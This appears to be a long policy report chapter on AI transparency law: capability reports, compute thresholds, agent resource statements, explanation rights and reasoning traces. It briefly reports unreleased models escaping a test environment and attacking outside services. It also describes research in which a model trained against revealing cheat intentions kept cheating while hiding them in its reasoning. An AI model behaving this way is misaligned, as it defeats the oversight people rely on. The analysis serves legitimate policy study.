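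| Illinois, from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Similar to California | Apparently no separate right | Safety incidents |
| European Union, since August 2025 | Summary of training data; some summaries of safety reports under the code | Documentation of capabilities and limitations | Technical documentation on request; full safety reports under the code |

A European vendor of purchasing agents can therefore demand information about the underlying model that an American vendor has to obtain by contract. European law requires this disclosure only to companies that build systems, so the pump manufacturer, which just uses the finished agent, must rely on whatever its vendor agrees to tell it.

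### Models that a developer keeps for itself

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it "deploys" a model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party. A developer that uses a model only for its own research or programming never has to publish a report on it, however capable the model is. The developer's public framework must explain how it manages the risks of internal use, but the framework describes policy rather than any particular model.

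California's government learns somewhat more than the public, because large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The office must restrict access to these summaries, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's public-records law. New York and Illinois modelled their laws on California's, so the public there probably learns just as little about internal models.

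In Europe, most duties begin when a developer puts a model on the market, with two partial exceptions. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, which can happen during training. Under the code of practice, signatories should also assess risks throughout a model's development. Neither exception gives the public a report on what an unreleased model can do.

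### What a rival learns from a capability report

Rivals usually learn little from published scores that they could not have guessed. *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an early 2025 forecast by researchers for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. They expected the best score to rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent by early 2026, and the leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80 percent. A competitor that had read the forecast would have learned almost nothing from that result. It would learn more from a score far above the trend, which would suggest that the developer had found a new method.

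A test method is more useful to a rival, which can copy it instead of paying to design its own. But the developer loses little from this, and customers gain a way to compare products. If the exact questions become public, however, developers may train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores will then no longer measure ability. A developer can publish the method and a few examples while an outside evaluator keeps the remaining questions private.

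The most valuable information is the technique that produced the capability, such as the choice of training data or the way the developer rewarded good answers, because a rival could apply it directly to its own model. A customer who wants to know whether a purchasing agent can detect forged invoices does not need to know the technique, and SB 53 does not list it among the contents of a release report. In Europe, the AI Office can ask about training methods but must protect trade secrets.

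Rivals can also copy an ability without learning the technique behind it, by training their own models on the original model's outputs, which is called distillation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect this copying. A system card may help a copier choose which abilities to target, but the copier still needs access to the model. Once a developer sells that access, not disclosing the model's strengths offers little protection.

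### Why the existence of a capability can be a secret

A developer may want to hide the fact that something is possible. Suppose a rival is considering a research project that would cost $10 million and earn $50 million if it worked. If the rival thinks it has a 10 percent chance of success, the expected return is $5 million, so it will not start. Then it learns that the developer has already succeeded. If this raises its estimate to 60 percent, the expected return becomes $30 million and the project is worthwhile, even though the rival has learned nothing about how to do it.

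German physicists held prisoner at Farm Hall, an English country house, had a similar experience in August 1945. Werner Heisenberg, who had worked on Germany's nuclear programme, at first doubted the news that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb. About a week later, he lectured the other prisoners on how such a bomb could work, and his account was much better than the one he had given on the first evening. He already knew the physics, but he learned from the news that the problem had a solution and was worth another look.

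The existence of a capability can probably qualify as a trade secret, but it rarely remains secret after a product launch, because a vendor has to tell customers what its product does. SB 53's requirement to report at release therefore does little harm to developers' secrecy about capabilities. A public report on an internal model could do much more harm, since it might reveal a research success months before any product. Legislators who wanted the public to know about internal models could reduce that harm by requiring developers to send the report to the regulator at once but delaying its publication.

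A firm that uses agents can have the same kind of secret. If the pump manufacturer's agent can predict when a supplier is short of cash, the manufacturer can time its orders to get a discount. A supplier that knew about this ability would take more care to hide its finances, even if it didn't know how the agent made its predictions.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

Some capabilities are dangerous to publish whether or not they have commercial value. In 2026, while testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption used on the internet and reported them to the US government. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public, and that the two companies would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

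The government had already issued a partial warning. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, urged the operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography. This encryption is designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies say it uses different mathematics that does not have the same weaknesses. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reported that the NSA did not say which systems were vulnerable.

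Anthropic had handled another discovery differently, publishing AI-assisted research on November 30 about weaknesses in lattice cryptography, a leading basis for post-quantum systems. Goldwasser (2026) wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the new attack would need quantum computing resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use. Publication thus gave cryptographers time to study the problem without giving attackers anything they could use soon. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, but also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

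The partial warning of December 2 caused a problem by revealing that weaknesses existed, but it could still be the best choice. Suppose, as an invented example, that without a warning attackers would need 36 months to find a weakness and organisations would take 60 months to replace their encryption. With a warning, attackers would need only 18 months because they would know there was a weakness to find, but organisations would replace their encryption in 12 months.

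| What the developer reveals | Attackers succeed after | Organisations are safe after | Period of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 months | 60 months | 24 months |
| That a weakness exists | 18 months | 12 months | None |
| The full method | At once | 12 months | 12 months |

The warning works only if defenders act on it faster than attackers do. If defenders needed 24 months instead of 12, they would be in danger for six months, which is still better than if they had no warning. Attackers can also store encrypted messages now and read them once they have a method, and new encryption cannot protect the copies they already have. This matters little for the pump manufacturer's price limit, which will be out of date next quarter, but a hospital's records stay sensitive for decades.

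A vague warning can also cause unnecessary alarm. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes a week of online speculation, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days. The companies' joint statement probably calmed some of this by ruling out an immediate threat and confirming that the post-quantum standards were unaffected, neither of which would help anyone build an attack.

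The Trump administration also reportedly tried to limit the research itself. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that it had asked the companies to pause work on the mathematics behind encryption, partly for fear that China would steal it. It was unclear whether all the companies complied. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that by December 8 the NSA was disputing reports that it had requested a pause. Goldwasser supports caution in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing the research, since adversaries could make the same discoveries on their own. The risk of theft is a reasonable objection, but it more directly supports improving security at the laboratories than limiting research.

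SB 53 might not have required the companies to tell California about the weaknesses. The models were unreleased, so no public report was due. In addition, the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human supervision. That definition may not cover a model that helps human codebreakers find a flaw, even if they could use the flaw to do enormous damage.

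### Telling security secrets from commercial ones

A developer that withholds information may cite security, claiming that publication would harm other people, or commercial confidentiality, claiming that it would harm the developer. The two claims justify different kinds of secrecy. A company can waive its commercial interest in a training technique, but it has no right to waive the public's interest in keeping an attack on bank encryption secret.

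Commercial and security secrets also differ in who should be told and when the secrecy should end. A developer most wants to keep a commercial secret from competitors, but may need to tell them first about a security weakness because they run systems that need repair. Once nearly everyone has replaced the vulnerable encryption, publishing the weakness does little harm and helps cryptographers avoid repeating the mistake. A profitable training technique, however, may remain worth hiding for as long as rivals lack it.

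Security and commercial motives for withholding information can be hard to separate. The dates of the cryptographic discoveries might help an attacker judge how difficult the weaknesses are to find, but they would also show competitors how quickly OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models were improving. The joint statement gives no separate reason for withholding the dates, so outsiders cannot tell which concern mattered more. One way to test a security claim is to ask whether the developer would show the information to a qualified outsider who must keep it secret and has no connection to a rival. If the developer refuses, its motive may be commercial.

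The choice of outsider matters too. The NSA has the expertise to judge a cryptographic weakness, but it might prefer to leave one unrepaired so that it can read foreign messages. VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models and had not explained why it kept these interventions quiet. An independent cryptographer with a security clearance would have less reason than either the NSA or the developer to keep a weakness secret for too long.

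## Disclosing computing power, energy, money and access

The harm an AI system can do depends on its resources as well as its capabilities. Developers use chips, electricity and money to build models. A running agent has the resources its deployer gives it, such as a budget, passwords, software tools and permission to start sub-agents. Several laws regulate models based on how much computing power was used to train them. No law in the United States or the European Union yet requires deployers in general to report what their agents control.

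### Estimating the computation behind a model

Training a language model consists mostly of multiplications and additions, so engineers measure training compute by counting these operations. The usual estimate for the main training run is

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, or weights, and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

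| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Highest threshold it would cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | EU, general-purpose model (10²³) |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | EU, general-purpose model (10²³) |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | EU, systemic risk (10²⁵) |
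| Invented example | 1 trillion | 50 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | California, frontier model (10²⁶) |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. An outsider who put the larger number into the formula would overestimate the computation 18-fold. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model generates many answers and the developer rewards the good ones. Developers now use a lot of computation for this stage, so they have to add it separately.

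The European Commission's (2025) guidelines include an annex on training compute. The law firm BCLP explains that developers can calculate the number of operations from the model's architecture, as above, or track the use of their chips. For Llama 3.1, Meta reported 30.84 million hours on chips that can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. Training runs rarely reach that speed, and Meta's reached about 40 percent of it. Multiplying these figures gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, 16 percent more than the formula gives. The two estimates are close enough that a regulator could notice if a developer understated its computation by half.

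### What a threshold can and cannot do

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before the model exists and can be tested. More computation has generally produced more capable models, so a compute threshold gives governments early warning. It also exempts most small firms. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the lowest European threshold, 10²³ operations, helps identify general-purpose models that can generate language, images or video.

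A company that modifies someone else's model can also become responsible for it under European law. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that this normally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the vendor that supplies the pump manufacturer's purchasing agent trained Llama 3.1 further on a billion tokens of purchasing correspondence, it would use about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly one five-thousandth of the amount that would make it a provider of the model.

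Compute thresholds become less accurate as training methods improve. If developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach the same ability, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and will fall outside California's law despite being just as dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommend that governments be able to replace the measure as well as update the number. Lowering the number would broaden the definition, and the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would impose needless regulation on fairly harmless models.

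SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much computation they used, so competitors learn at most that a model passed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The exact figure would be more useful to them. A developer who saw that a rival's model performed as well as its own with a tenth of the computation would know that a much more efficient method exists.

A rival could also combine the figure with other information. If it had worked out that a model uses a trillion parameters per token, and the developer disclosed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, it could use the formula to calculate that the model was trained on 50 trillion tokens. If the developer disclosed only a range, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, the result could be between 17 trillion and 167 trillion. A regulator deciding whether a law applies rarely needs more precision than this range gives, except near a threshold.

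### Compute and energy reports in Europe

A developer notifying the European Commission that a model has reached or will reach 10²⁵ operations must include its estimate and the method used to make it, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document training compute, training time and known or estimated energy consumption. BCLP notes that the code of practice includes a standard form with fields for computation and energy.

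The AI Office can request these figures. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* explains that the law has a separate list for companies that build on the model, which omits computation and energy. The training data summary that developers must publish does not cover them either.

Energy figures matter for the climate and for local electricity supplies, and regulators can also use them to check a developer's compute estimate. A developer that publishes its energy use therefore also reveals its computation. Meta's chips each drew up to 700 watts, so 30.84 million chip hours come to about 21.6 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling. Anyone who knew that figure and the type of chip could work back to the chip hours, and from those to the number of operations.

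A separate European rule avoids this problem by requiring reports on data centres instead of models. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use every year, and the public sees only national totals. Even the total for a single large data centre would reveal little about one training run, because the centre both trains models and serves customers. But nobody can use these totals to compare how much energy two models use.

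### How much AI research AI is doing

Developers increasingly use AI to write code and run experiments for the next model. If this speeds up research enough, dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them, and people would check less of the work that produced them. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* quotes the computer scientist I. J. Good, who predicted in 1964 that such a feedback loop would cause an "intelligence explosion". It adds that other observers see only AI tools helping in projects that people still run. According to the think tank IFP, Anthropic's own tests suggest that its Mythos models began a faster trend, but independent tests by the research group Epoch AI had found no acceleration by August 2026.

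Companies hold much of the evidence that could settle this. IFP finds that American law requires them to disclose almost nothing publicly about how far they have automated their research, or how they divide computing power between training, experiments and customers. The US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report to the government on frontier models and computing clusters (Insurance Journal, 2024), but the proposal stalled after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

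Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants to make developers disclose how they use AI to build new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on the proposal in October in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. ARI's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), had described how a disclosure system could work. The system would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

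These developers would report to the federal government every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a major change. The main figure would be the share of computing power used for autonomous work in each area of research. Developers would also report how much of the AI's output people examine, and whether reviewers have enough time and information to find mistakes. The reports would be confidential. The government would publish combined findings, and developers would publish summaries covering only safety, evaluation and oversight.

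The share of computing power that a developer uses for autonomous research can fall while the total amount of that research grows. If a developer cuts the share from 20 to 15 percent but quadruples its total computing power, the computing power used for autonomous research triples. The government would therefore need the totals as well as the shares. The figures on human review matter because a developer could have an employee approve every experiment with one click and call the work supervised.

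This information is valuable to competitors. If the share jumped from 5 to 40 percent, they would learn that automated research had started to produce useful results, and a breakdown by area would show where. IFP considers such concerns manageable and would like companies to publish most of the information, but it does not think the law should require it. It points out that OpenAI published the architecture and training recipe of GPT-3 in 2020. ARI thinks disclosure must be mandatory because developers have reasons to keep this information private. Its case is stronger for figures about individual companies, since a developer that is the only one to publish them helps its rivals and learns nothing in return. Voluntary publication may work better for general scientific findings that most laboratories already know.

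Congress is considering narrower measures. According to IFP, the FRONTIER Act would require confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model is shown to be capable of substantially speeding up AI research. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes another bill that would give federal evaluators more information about this ability.

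Securities law could also require disclosure. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies describe their AI strategy, risks and dependencies in annual reports and promptly disclose major AI incidents. It also proposes extending public reporting to large private firms. But investors mainly need to know what affects a company's value, and a danger to other people may not affect it.

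### What a resource statement for an agent could contain

A resource statement would list what a running agent can spend, enter, use and start. For the purchasing agent, it might look like this:

| Resource | Possible entry | What could go wrong | What a supplier or rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $2 million a quarter; $200,000 a day; approval needed for orders above $100,000 | A faulty agent spends the budget before anyone notices | How much the manufacturer can pay, and how to avoid human approval |
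| Accounts and tools | Reads stock records, the production schedule and past contracts; sends email; places orders; cannot enter the bank account | An attacker uses the agent to steal files | Which software the manufacturer uses |
| Sub-agents | 12 running, 20 allowed; each may spend $20,000; none may start others | Small orders add up to a large one | Roughly how many negotiations are under way |
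| Rented computing power | Up to $3,000 a month | The agent runs far more copies than anyone intended | How much of its buying the manufacturer has automated |
| Ability to acquire more | May not borrow, open accounts or raise its own limits | The agent escapes all its other limits | Very little |

The daily limit matters because a limit on each order does not control the total. An agent that could place one $100,000 order a minute would spend the quarterly budget in 20 minutes. The ban on further sub-agents matters for a similar reason. If the main agent started three sub-agents, each of those started three more, and so on for four generations, there would be 120 sub-agents. With $20,000 each, they could spend $2.4 million, more than the whole budget, without any of them exceeding its limit. The manufacturer can prevent this by making them all draw on one shared allowance.

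A list of permissions can also understate an agent's access. Many services send password-reset links by email, so an agent that can read a mailbox may be able to enter every account linked to that address. IFP describes a more serious case from July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. An accurate list of those models' permissions would not have revealed this. Someone has to test what an agent can reach and compare the result with the access its owner meant to give it.

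The manufacturer and its auditor need the full statement. A supplier needs only confirmation that the manufacturer will honour a particular order. A regulator probably has little reason to want regular reports on an agent that buys pump components. It has more reason to want them from an operator whose agents can together commit hundreds of millions of dollars a day, and financial regulators already have experience with investors of that size.

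### How financial regulators limit the cost

Investment managers in the United States also want to hide what they own, because other investors may copy them or buy ahead of them. Under a 1975 law, managers with at least $100 million in listed shares and similar securities must publicly report those holdings on Form 13F within 45 days of the end of each quarter.

A threshold can remove most of the reporting burden while keeping most of the information. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed raising the 13F threshold to $3.5 billion. About 90% of managers would no longer have had to report, but because a few managers hold so much, about 90% of holdings by value would still have been reported. Many companies and investors opposed the change, and the SEC did not adopt it. A law on agents could similarly cover only deployers whose agents can commit very large sums without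 approval.

The 45-day delay gives managers time to finish trading, but it protects only information that goes out of date quickly. In *Copycat Funds* (2004), Mary Margaret Frank and colleagues compared expensive American mutual funds of the 1990s with hypothetical funds that bought the same shares after each disclosure. Although the real funds disclosed their holdings only twice a year, the copies earned about as much after expenses. For the purchasing agent, a delay of one quarter would hide how urgently the manufacturer needs a part. It would be much less useful for hiding the $100,000 approval limit, which may not change for years.

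Investment managers can ask the SEC to keep a holding confidential for longer, for example while they are still buying. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, left its growing stake in the insurer Chubb out of its public reports for two quarters. When it revealed the $6.7 billion stake in May 2024, Chubb's share price rose. If Berkshire had disclosed its first purchases on the usual schedule, it would probably have paid more for the rest. An AI developer could use a similar procedure to delay publishing how much computation it used to develop an unreleased model, if it told the regulator immediately and had to justify each delay.

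Large-trader reporting goes only to the regulator. Under a 2011 SEC rule, anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day must register with the SEC, which assigns an identification number. The trader gives this number to its brokers, which keep records of its trades and send them to the SEC on request. The SEC can then combine trades made through many brokers, each of which sees only part of the activity, without relying on what the trader reports. A similar number could let a regulator combine what cloud providers and payment companies know about one principal's agents.

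The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, collects large traders' positions daily but publishes only weekly totals for groups of traders. It leaves out markets where fewer than 20 traders hold positions large enough to report, because readers could otherwise guess individual traders' positions.

By that standard, a regulator could publish almost nothing about frontier developers, since ARI's blueprint would cover only a handful. Suppose three developers use 100 units of computing power for autonomous research, and the government publishes only the total. A developer that used 40 units would know its two rivals used 60 between them. If there were only two developers, each could work out the other's figure exactly. The government could reduce the problem by waiting a year and publishing a broad range, such as "between 50 and 200 units", but the public would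 then learn about a sudden acceleration too late to respond.

Financial reports also benefit from common units. A share of Chubb is the same whoever owns it, and banks and brokers keep independent records of it. Training operations come close to being a common unit, but "autonomous research" and access to a mailbox do not. Until a regulator defined these terms, two honest developers could report very different figures for the same work.

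Permissions can also change much faster than a share portfolio. Fund managers sometimes buy successful shares just before a reporting date to make their choices look better. A deployer could similarly cut its agents' permissions for one evening and restore them the next morning. A report should therefore give the highest spending limit and the largest number of copies during the quarter, taken from the activity log.

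Finally, an investor's importance to the market depends largely on how much it owns, but an agent with a budget of $50 could do great damage if it obtained the password to a hospital's computers. A threshold based on money would miss that agent. For systems with access to hospitals, power grids or other critical services, the duty to report would have to depend on that access, regardless of budget.

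## Disclosing how an AI system reached a decision

A supplier that loses the pump manufacturer's order for motor controllers wants to know why, so that it can correct a mistake, make a better offer next time or sue. It may not care which model the purchasing agent runs on or how much the agent can spend. A law that gave the supplier a right to know why it lost could require several kinds of information, and the most detailed kind is not always the most useful.

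### Explanations, logs, traces and weights

| What a duty might demand | What it shows | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation for the affected person | The main reasons for one decision, in plain language | Part of the decision rule; more if people pool their explanations |
| The activity log | Inputs, actions, approvals and times | Prices, contacts, plans and other people's personal data |
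| The reasoning trace | The text the model wrote on the way to its decision | Training material for a rival's model, and any secrets in the text |
| Code or weights | How the system works; with the weights, how a copy behaves in tests | Much or all of the product |

An agent's log might show that it opened a supplier's quote at 10:02 and rejected it at 10:03 without asking an employee, but not necessarily why. The software around the model normally writes the log, so if the agent cannot edit the file, an auditor does not have to rely on the model's own account. If each entry carries an agent identifier, the auditor can also tell which sub-agent acted.

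Code shows how a decision was reached when the vendor has written a fixed rule, such as rejecting any supplier with more than two late deliveries. If the vendor left the choice to the model, the code shows only that the agent called the model. The model's weights do not show why a particular supplier was rejected either, but an inspector can use a copy of the model to repeat the decision under slightly different conditions. Cryptography may eventually let a firm prove that it followed a rule without revealing the rule.

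### The refused phone contract

The leading European ruling on explaining automated decisions is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her a poor risk.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. They can also give their own view and contest the result. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The firm went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

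Dun & Bradstreet had told her very little. It said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court ruled against the firm in October 2019. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the firm had done enough, although the firm had disclosed nothing further.

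CK challenged the city's decision before a Vienna court, which asked an expert what the firm should hand over. The expert said it should disclose CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the points she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data earned the same points. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of other people's scores that the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what the firm told her. The Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice, which interprets European law. The national court still decides the dispute, as the Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains.

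In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to follow, and it must let her understand which of her data the firm used and how. A firm must give one even if its system is complicated.

The Court also held that a firm does not meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. It reasoned that the right is meant to help people understand a decision so they can contest it, and most people could do little with an algorithm. The ruling therefore protects firms to some extent, since they will rarely have to give customers the whole rule.

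However, a formula can expose a false explanation, and CK had good reason to distrust the explanation she received. The word "actually" helps her because, if the phone company relied on a different result from the one Dun & Bradstreet sent her, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it arrived at the result the phone company used. She would still need someone else to check that the new explanation was true.

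### A counterfactual explanation

The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. In an invented example, a credit-rating firm accepts anyone who scores at least 60 points. Applicants start with 50 points and gain 3 for each year at the same address and 1 for each €100 of monthly income. They lose 15 for each missed payment and 15 for living in certain districts.

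| Fact about the applicant | Points | Change that would have been enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 50 | None possible |
| Two years at the same address | 6 | Seven years |
| Income of €1,900 a month | 19 | €3,400 a month |
| One missed payment | −15 | No missed payment |
| Lives in a penalised district | −15 | Living in another district |
| **Total** | **45** | |

The applicant is 15 points short. If she never missed a payment, she now knows that correcting her payment record would get her the contract. She could not easily have learned this from a formula with hundreds of terms.

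The firm could also tell her only that she needed an income of €3,400. That would be true, but it would hide the penalty for her district, which might be unlawful discrimination. Several counterfactuals are usually true at once, and the firm has a reason to choose the least embarrassing one. Under the ruling, mentioning only income would probably not be enough, because the applicant would not know which of her data the firm had used.

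Full answers reveal more to competitors. Five more years at an address would have helped the applicant as much as €1,500 more in monthly income, so a rival could infer that the firm treats each year as equal to €300 a month. If the rival guessed that the firm simply adds up points, it could predict the outcome for every applicant in those districts with one missed payment. Real credit models have more factors and complicated rules, so one explanation reveals less, but a rival could collect many. Rounding the numbers would reveal less without making the explanation much less useful.

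### Who decides what is secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that European law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A firm that thinks an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can withhold part of the information, but it should not leave the person with no information.

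This takes the decision about secrecy away from the firm, which has an obvious interest in the outcome. A judge could also check Dun & Bradstreet's explanation against the formula and other people's scores without showing either to CK. But somebody has to complain and wait. CK's dispute was over €10 a month, and more than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling in her favour and the judgment of the Court of Justice. An authority also needs staff who can understand the formula, and a language model has no formula of that kind.

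### The AI Act's duties and their postponement

The European Union's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act specifies minimum contents only for the records of systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. For each use, those records must include the start and end times, the database searched, the data that led to a match and the people who checked the result.

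Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Six months may be enough to investigate an accident that people notice at once, but it would have been too short for CK, whose dispute lasted many times longer.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. A person can ask the deployer of most kinds of high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

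The right in Article 86 is broader than the GDPR's in that it covers any decision a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if an employee makes the final choice. The GDPR's right covers only decisions that software makes alone, so a firm might avoid it by having an employee genuinely review each case. However, Article 86 applies only to the Act's list of high-risk uses, and only where no other European law already provides the same right.

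These duties were due to start in August 2026. In July, the European Union postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses, including the logging rules, to December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028. It said technical standards and national authorities were late. It did not postpone the right to explanation in Article 86, but that right probably has no practical effect until December 2027 because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply before then. The GDPR still applies, so *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is the main European source of a right to explanation in the meantime.

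Systems already on the market on the new dates will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor could therefore gain by releasing its agent in November 2027. The advantage may not last, because vendors often replace an agent's underlying model or add new tools, and a regulator might well regard either as a significant change.

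It is also unclear how much detail an agent's log will need. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reported in April that the standard on logging and human oversight was still a working draft and that the AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents. A log that recorded only "order placed" would be nearly useless to an investigator, but one that recorded every email the agent read would contain other people's secrets.

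### Why developers hide reasoning traces

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI hid this reasoning from users and showed them a model-written summary instead. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives the user's experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model as the main reasons for hiding it.

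OpenAI hid its model's reasoning traces for monitoring as well as competitive reasons. It hoped to read the traces for signs of trouble, such as a plan to manipulate the user. It thought this would work only if it did not train the model to make its reasoning polite or compliant, because a model trained that way might write acceptable reasoning and still misbehave. Without that training, the reasoning might contain things OpenAI did not want its customers to see, and hiding the traces let the company leave them uncensored.

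Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI provided evidence for this concern in their 2025 paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They penalised a model during training whenever its trace revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its traces no longer revealed the intention. A law requiring developers to publish traces could have the same effect, since every developer would want its model's traces to look good.

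Neither competition nor monitoring justifies hiding a trace from a regulator who must keep it confidential and who wants the uncensored text for the same reason OpenAI does. However, if regulators fined developers for the contents of their traces, developers would again have a reason to clean them up. Regulators would do better to treat a suspicious trace as grounds for an investigation and base any penalty on what the system did.

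### How rivals learn from traces

Distillation usually works as follows:

1. The copier sends the stronger model many questions, often through ordinary customer accounts.
2. It saves the answers and, if it can get them, the reasoning traces.
3. It discards answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. It trains its own model to predict the saved text, piece by piece, when given the same questions.

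A trace makes the third and fourth steps much more productive. If an answer is 50 tokens long and its trace is 2,000, the copier has 41 times as much text to learn from as with the answer alone, including the intermediate steps.

In the January 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek measured the benefit using its own model, R1. It used R1 to help prepare about 800,000 training examples, many with full reasoning. A smaller model trained on these examples solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. The same model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by rewarding correct answers instead. The distillation was legitimate because DeepSeek owned R1 and allowed others to copy it.

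American developers say that competitors also distil their models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies in February of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it down step by step. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses and other account data. Anthropic competes with all three and has lobbied for limits on chip exports to China, so it had reasons to publicise the problem.

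In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) supported the general accusation in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They named six companies, including these three, and listed the extraction of reasoning among their methods. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt, first seen in early July, to obtain reasoning that OpenAI had hidden from users. The operators had manipulated their exchanges with the models, without breaking encryption or entering a database. OpenAI linked part of the activity to Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that it offered no hard evidence for the link.

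Hiding traces therefore makes copying harder without preventing it. A rival can still ask for step-by-step explanations, or use the stronger model to grade its own model's answers, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did. The commercial case for secrecy is still fairly strong, because a law requiring developers to show every trace to every customer would make copying easier. The case is much weaker for a single trace of a disputed decision, because one trace adds almost nothing to a set of 800,000 examples, though it may still contain the deployer's secrets.

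### Whether a trace is reliable evidence

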